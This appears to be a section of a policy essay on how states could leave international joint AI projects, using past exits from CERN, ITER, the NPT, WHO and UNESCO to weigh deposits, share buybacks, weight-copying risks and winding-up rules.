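The states that left CERN did so over money. Yugoslavia had struggled to pay its dues, and warned the council informally in May 1961 before giving formal notice in September. It left at the end of that year, although the notice rule required it to stay until the end of 1962. CERN seems not to have tried to hold Yugoslavia to the rule, and would have gained little by keeping a member that could not pay.

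Before withdrawing from CERN, Spain asked for a discount. CERN cut Spain's dues by 50% in 1964, 35% in 1965 and 20% in 1966, according to CERN's *Member states*. Spain then asked for another 35% cut from 1967, and the finance committee refused. The government gave notice, asked the council to suspend it while the government looked for a way to stay, and reported in June 1969 that it had found none. The withdrawal took effect retroactively from the end of 1968. Spain rejoined in 1983 and is now the fifth-largest contributor.

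Austria announced in May 2009 that it would leave CERN, then reversed the decision within two weeks. On 7 May its science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed leaving at the end of 2010. Austria paid CERN about €16 million a year, which was 70% of its funding for international cooperation in the natural sciences (*Austria averts CERN withdrawal*, Physics Today, 2009). CERN's Director-General met Hahn four days after the announcement, but they agreed only to hold further talks between experts (CERN, 2009). Physicists objected, and more than 32,000 people signed a petition (Banks, *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*, 2009). Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled Hahn at a press conference on 18 May (Spiegel and Ellmeier, *Hahn's False Move*, 2009). The long notice period let Austria change its mind before it had lost anything.

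The United States left ITER before construction began. It had joined the European Union, Japan and Russia in the design phase in 1992, but Congress stopped the funding in 1998 and the United States was out by the following year. The other three carried on and redesigned the reactor at roughly half the cost. The United States returned to the talks in 2003 and got the same 1/11 share of construction as China and India. The ITER agreement contains no charge for the years it missed. The United States had no say in the redesign, but it came back to a cheaper project, so its case does little to discourage withdrawal.

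Britain left ITER without using the exit clause. It had taken part through Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, and lost its place when it left both Euratom and the EU. In 2023 it decided not to return. If the EU paid on behalf of its members in a "CERN for AI", a country could likewise leave the project by leaving the EU.

These departures did little harm because a leaver could not take the accelerator with it, and its scientists could still read the results. Leavers could also rejoin, and CERN and ITER had good reason to welcome their money.

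### Nuclear departures

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it left the IAEA, which requires no notice. In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, and North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. North Korea's threat to leave the NPT was clearly one reason for the deal, though not the only one.

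The arrangement collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT and argued that one day's notice was enough, because it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. The other parties have never agreed whether this was valid. North Korea kept its reactor, its spent fuel and everything its engineers had learned, and made its first bomb from the plutonium in that fuel. An AI treaty should at least require a member that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again before leaving.

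In the mid-1970s Iran, under the Shah, acquired an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, and lent about $1 billion to build its plant in return for the right to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its nuclear contracts, stopped paying and demanded its money back. France withheld the enriched uranium, including when Iran later asked for it. The two governments settled the dispute in 1991, with French repayments totalling about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but never got the uranium.

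The location of the valuable asset decided both cases, and the legal terms made surprisingly little difference. North Korea's asset was at home and Iran's was in France. A member that left with the model weights in its own data centres would be in North Korea's position, while one that had paid for a model running elsewhere would be in Iran's and might wait twelve years for a refund.

### American departures in 2025 and 2026

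The World Health Organization's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the Soviet Union and several allies walked out in 1949, the WHO treated them as inactive members, and when they returned some years later it accepted a small part of the missed dues as settlement. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current year. President Trump gave notice in January 2025 and the United States left in January 2026, with about $260 million in unpaid dues that nobody has a practical way to collect.

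In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 other international bodies and agreements, including the UN's climate convention. The country will leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, for the third time at the end of December, after departures in 1984 and 2018. When it rejoined in 2023, it agreed to pay off $619 million in arrears, which suggests that an organisation can collect old debts when the debtor wants something from it again.

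This is strong evidence that a joint AI project should not rely on debts that fall due after a member has left, at least if the member is powerful. It also matters for plans that depend on American membership, because a president can give notice on the first day of a term and the next president can reverse it, while a data centre and its power supply need commitments that outlast both presidencies.

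### Why a model changes the calculation

An organisation can cut off a leaver's access, but it cannot take back what the leaver's researchers know. If 200 of them spent three years learning how the project trains its models, they will take that knowledge home. The model weights are a bigger problem, since a leaver could hand over its official copy and keep another, and nobody could prove that it had not. A long notice period gives a member one to two years to make that copy while it still has access.

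Cutting off access to the weights on the day of notice would help only against a government that had not planned ahead, because one that knew the rule would copy the weights before giving notice. The project would therefore have to limit every member's access from the start, on the assumption that any of them might leave.

The right to leave also gives a member bargaining power, especially before an expensive training run. Suppose the next run in the five-member project costs €6 billion, of which B pays a quarter, or €1.5 billion. The new model would be worth €3 billion to B in its first year, so B would gain €1.5 billion by staying. If it left and bought access to an American model, it would gain, say, €1 billion, so leaving would cost it €0.5 billion.

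B's departure would cost the other members €1.5 billion, because they would have to cover B's share. They should therefore be willing to offer B a discount. With a discount of €0.5 billion, a departure would cost each side €1 billion. B would then pay €1 billion instead of €1.5 billion for the same model, without really wanting to leave. The other members don't know exactly what the model is worth to B, so they can't tell how serious its threat to leave is.

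After the run, B's decision to stay or leave depends on whether it has a copy of the model. Suppose the project trains a new model every year at the same price, and a model is worth €1.8 billion to B in the model's second year. The table gives B's net gain over two years in billions of euros, excluding the cost of running the models. The last column assumes that B has put down a deposit of €0.5 billion, which it loses if it leaves.

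| B's choice | No deposit | Deposit of €0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays for both runs | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Leaves before the first run | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Leaves after the first run without a copy | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Leaves after the first run with a copy | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Without a deposit, B does best by helping to pay for one model, taking a copy and leaving. If every member reasons this way, nobody pays for the second run. With the deposit, B does best by staying. The €0.5 billion deposit also removes B's bargaining power before the first run, because leaving would then cost B and the other members €1 billion each with no discount.

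The numbers are invented, and the deposit would have to be larger if models kept more of their value. In this example, leaving with a copy would become attractive again if the model kept over two-thirds of its value in the second year. A leaver might also keep its copy useful for longer by training it further.

### The missing clause in "Intelsat for AGI"

The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a member could therefore leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and would have to give twelve months' notice. A member that wanted to leave could argue that the draft is only an interim arrangement, which suggests that nobody meant to bind members forever. The others could reply that the project depends on members giving up their own frontier training, which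 suggests that they were meant to stay.

The gap matters most if the United States leaves. The draft does not require a leaver to sell or give up its shares, so the United States could claim 52% of the profits of a project it had left. The draft also does not specify whether those shares would still carry votes. At the start, the United States could also amend the treaty alone, so it could write its own exit terms.

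A small founder that expected the project to lose money might even find it attractive to leave. It would lose its vote and its larger share of the profits, but it could stay in good standing and receive an outsider's benefits for free. The founders could close this loophole by making a former member wait several years before it qualifies for those benefits.

The draft would also need a rule for hosts. ITER forbids its host to leave, but the United States, with half of the data centres, would be unlikely to accept that. Under ESA's rule, a host that left would pay for the property it kept. If each of five hosts starts with nearly €5 billion of equipment, as in the Centre for Future Generations' budget, depreciation would cut the equipment's value to roughly €2 billion after three years. That is a low price for a working data centre when new chips are scarce, so the treaty should require the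 host to pay the cost of replacing the equipment instead of its book value.

### Leaving an agreement to halt AI

Scher and colleagues propose much harsher exit terms for their agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. A member could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording they take from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have to give twelve months' notice, the same as in the Outer Space Treaty but longer than the convention's 90 days. During that time it would have to remove all its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, under the supervision of the remaining members.

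Leaving would not end the ban. The other members could still take what the draft calls protective actions, including sabotage and military strikes, against a former member that tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 even though the country had already left the NPT. They admit that the consequences did not stop North Korea.

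If a single country could cause a catastrophe, it makes sense that its promise to refrain has to outlast its membership. However, a government that has just decided the agreement endangers its supreme interests is unlikely to ship its chips abroad. The terms would work on a middle-sized country that depends on others for chips, but much less well on the United States or China, which are supposed to enforce them. A great power might also refuse to sign an agreement it could never safely leave.

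Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that their draft does not include. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, chips could need regular approval from several governments, or members could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left.

A joint AI project needs less than this, because its purpose is to build a model. It could ask a leaver to return the chips that the project paid for and let the leaver keep its own. But if the project also has a monopoly, as in MacAskill's plan, its members promise to stop their own frontier training, which raises the same problem. A country that has closed its laboratories would need years to rebuild them, so twelve months' notice of a partner's departure would not be enough.

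### Easy or hard exit

Countries can join a project more easily if they can leave it easily. A parliament that doubts the project can approve it for a few years as a trial, and a small member that keeps losing votes has a way out. Because members can leave, the majority also has some reason to treat the minority well.

Members' promises are more credible when leaving is difficult. A country should not commit to four years of chip orders with a partner that can leave after one, and a country that gives up its own laboratory needs to know that the others have given up theirs. CERN's record is reassuring but not very relevant, because its members risked only money.

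The two aims conflict less if the treaty has separate rules for money, knowledge and promises. A member could leave on a year's notice, once any training run it has joined has ended. It would pay its share of contracts already approved, as at ESA. Its duty to protect the project's secrets would continue indefinitely, and its promise not to train a rival model would last for some years. Under ITER's annex on intellectual property, both the licences and the obligations already survive a member's withdrawal.

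The leaver should also keep some benefit from the project. A fair equivalent of ITER's licences would be continued use, at cost, of the models it helped to pay for, for perhaps two years. The project would run the models in its own data centres. This would burden the other members little and give the leaver less excuse for taking a copy of the models.

### Deposits, shares and keys

If members pay deposits, the money should be held in a country that is not a member. If American banks hold the American deposit, for example, the US government can block the payment. The deposit also has to be in proportion to the damage a withdrawal would cause. In the example, €0.5 billion was enough for a member that paid a quarter of the costs. In "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would provide 78% of the early money, which its partners could not replace, so no deposit that Congress might approve would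 remove its bargaining power.

In a project that sells equity, shares are the obvious thing for a leaver to forfeit. Suppose a member has paid for a tenth of the data centres and leaves after three years. CERN's convention provides no refund to departing members. Repaying a tenth of the data centres' remaining value would cost about €1 billion and drain the project of cash just when it lost a contributor. As a compromise, the project could buy back the shares in instalments over several years and stop paying if the leaver trains a forbidden model or leaks secrets, so that the unpaid instalments serve as a second deposit.

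Of the proposals, Bostrom's company has the cleanest exit, because shareholders leave by selling their shares to somebody else, which takes no money out of the company. But a seller keeps whatever its engineers learned, and a rush of sales would lower the share price for everyone.

If each founder holds part of the key to the weights, the remaining founders should encrypt the weights again with a new key after each departure and destroy the old copies. Otherwise, six founders that left together would have enough parts to decrypt the weights.

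### Winding up

Departures can also end a project. CERN dissolves if it has fewer than five members, and the state where it has its seat then handles the liquidation. The remaining members divide any surplus in proportion to everything they have paid, or cover any deficit in proportion to their current dues. Former members have no share in either. This gives members a good reason to stay in an organisation with a surplus and to leave one with debts. An AI project with long leases and ageing chips would probably have debts.

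The ITER agreement runs for 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down. If research operations start in 2034, that leaves about three years for research. The council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously and at least six years before the expiry, so by October 2036. Any of the seven members could therefore seek a concession by threatening to block the extension, without threatening to withdraw.

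MacAskill's interim treaty also sets a deadline for a permanent settlement, but does not specify what happens if the members miss it. The project might continue under the old terms, which would suit the United States, or lapse and leave the models without an owner. Members can divide money and chips, but with a model they would have to either give each member a copy or destroy it. The founders should choose between these options before the first training run, while none of them knows who will hold the weights when the project ends.
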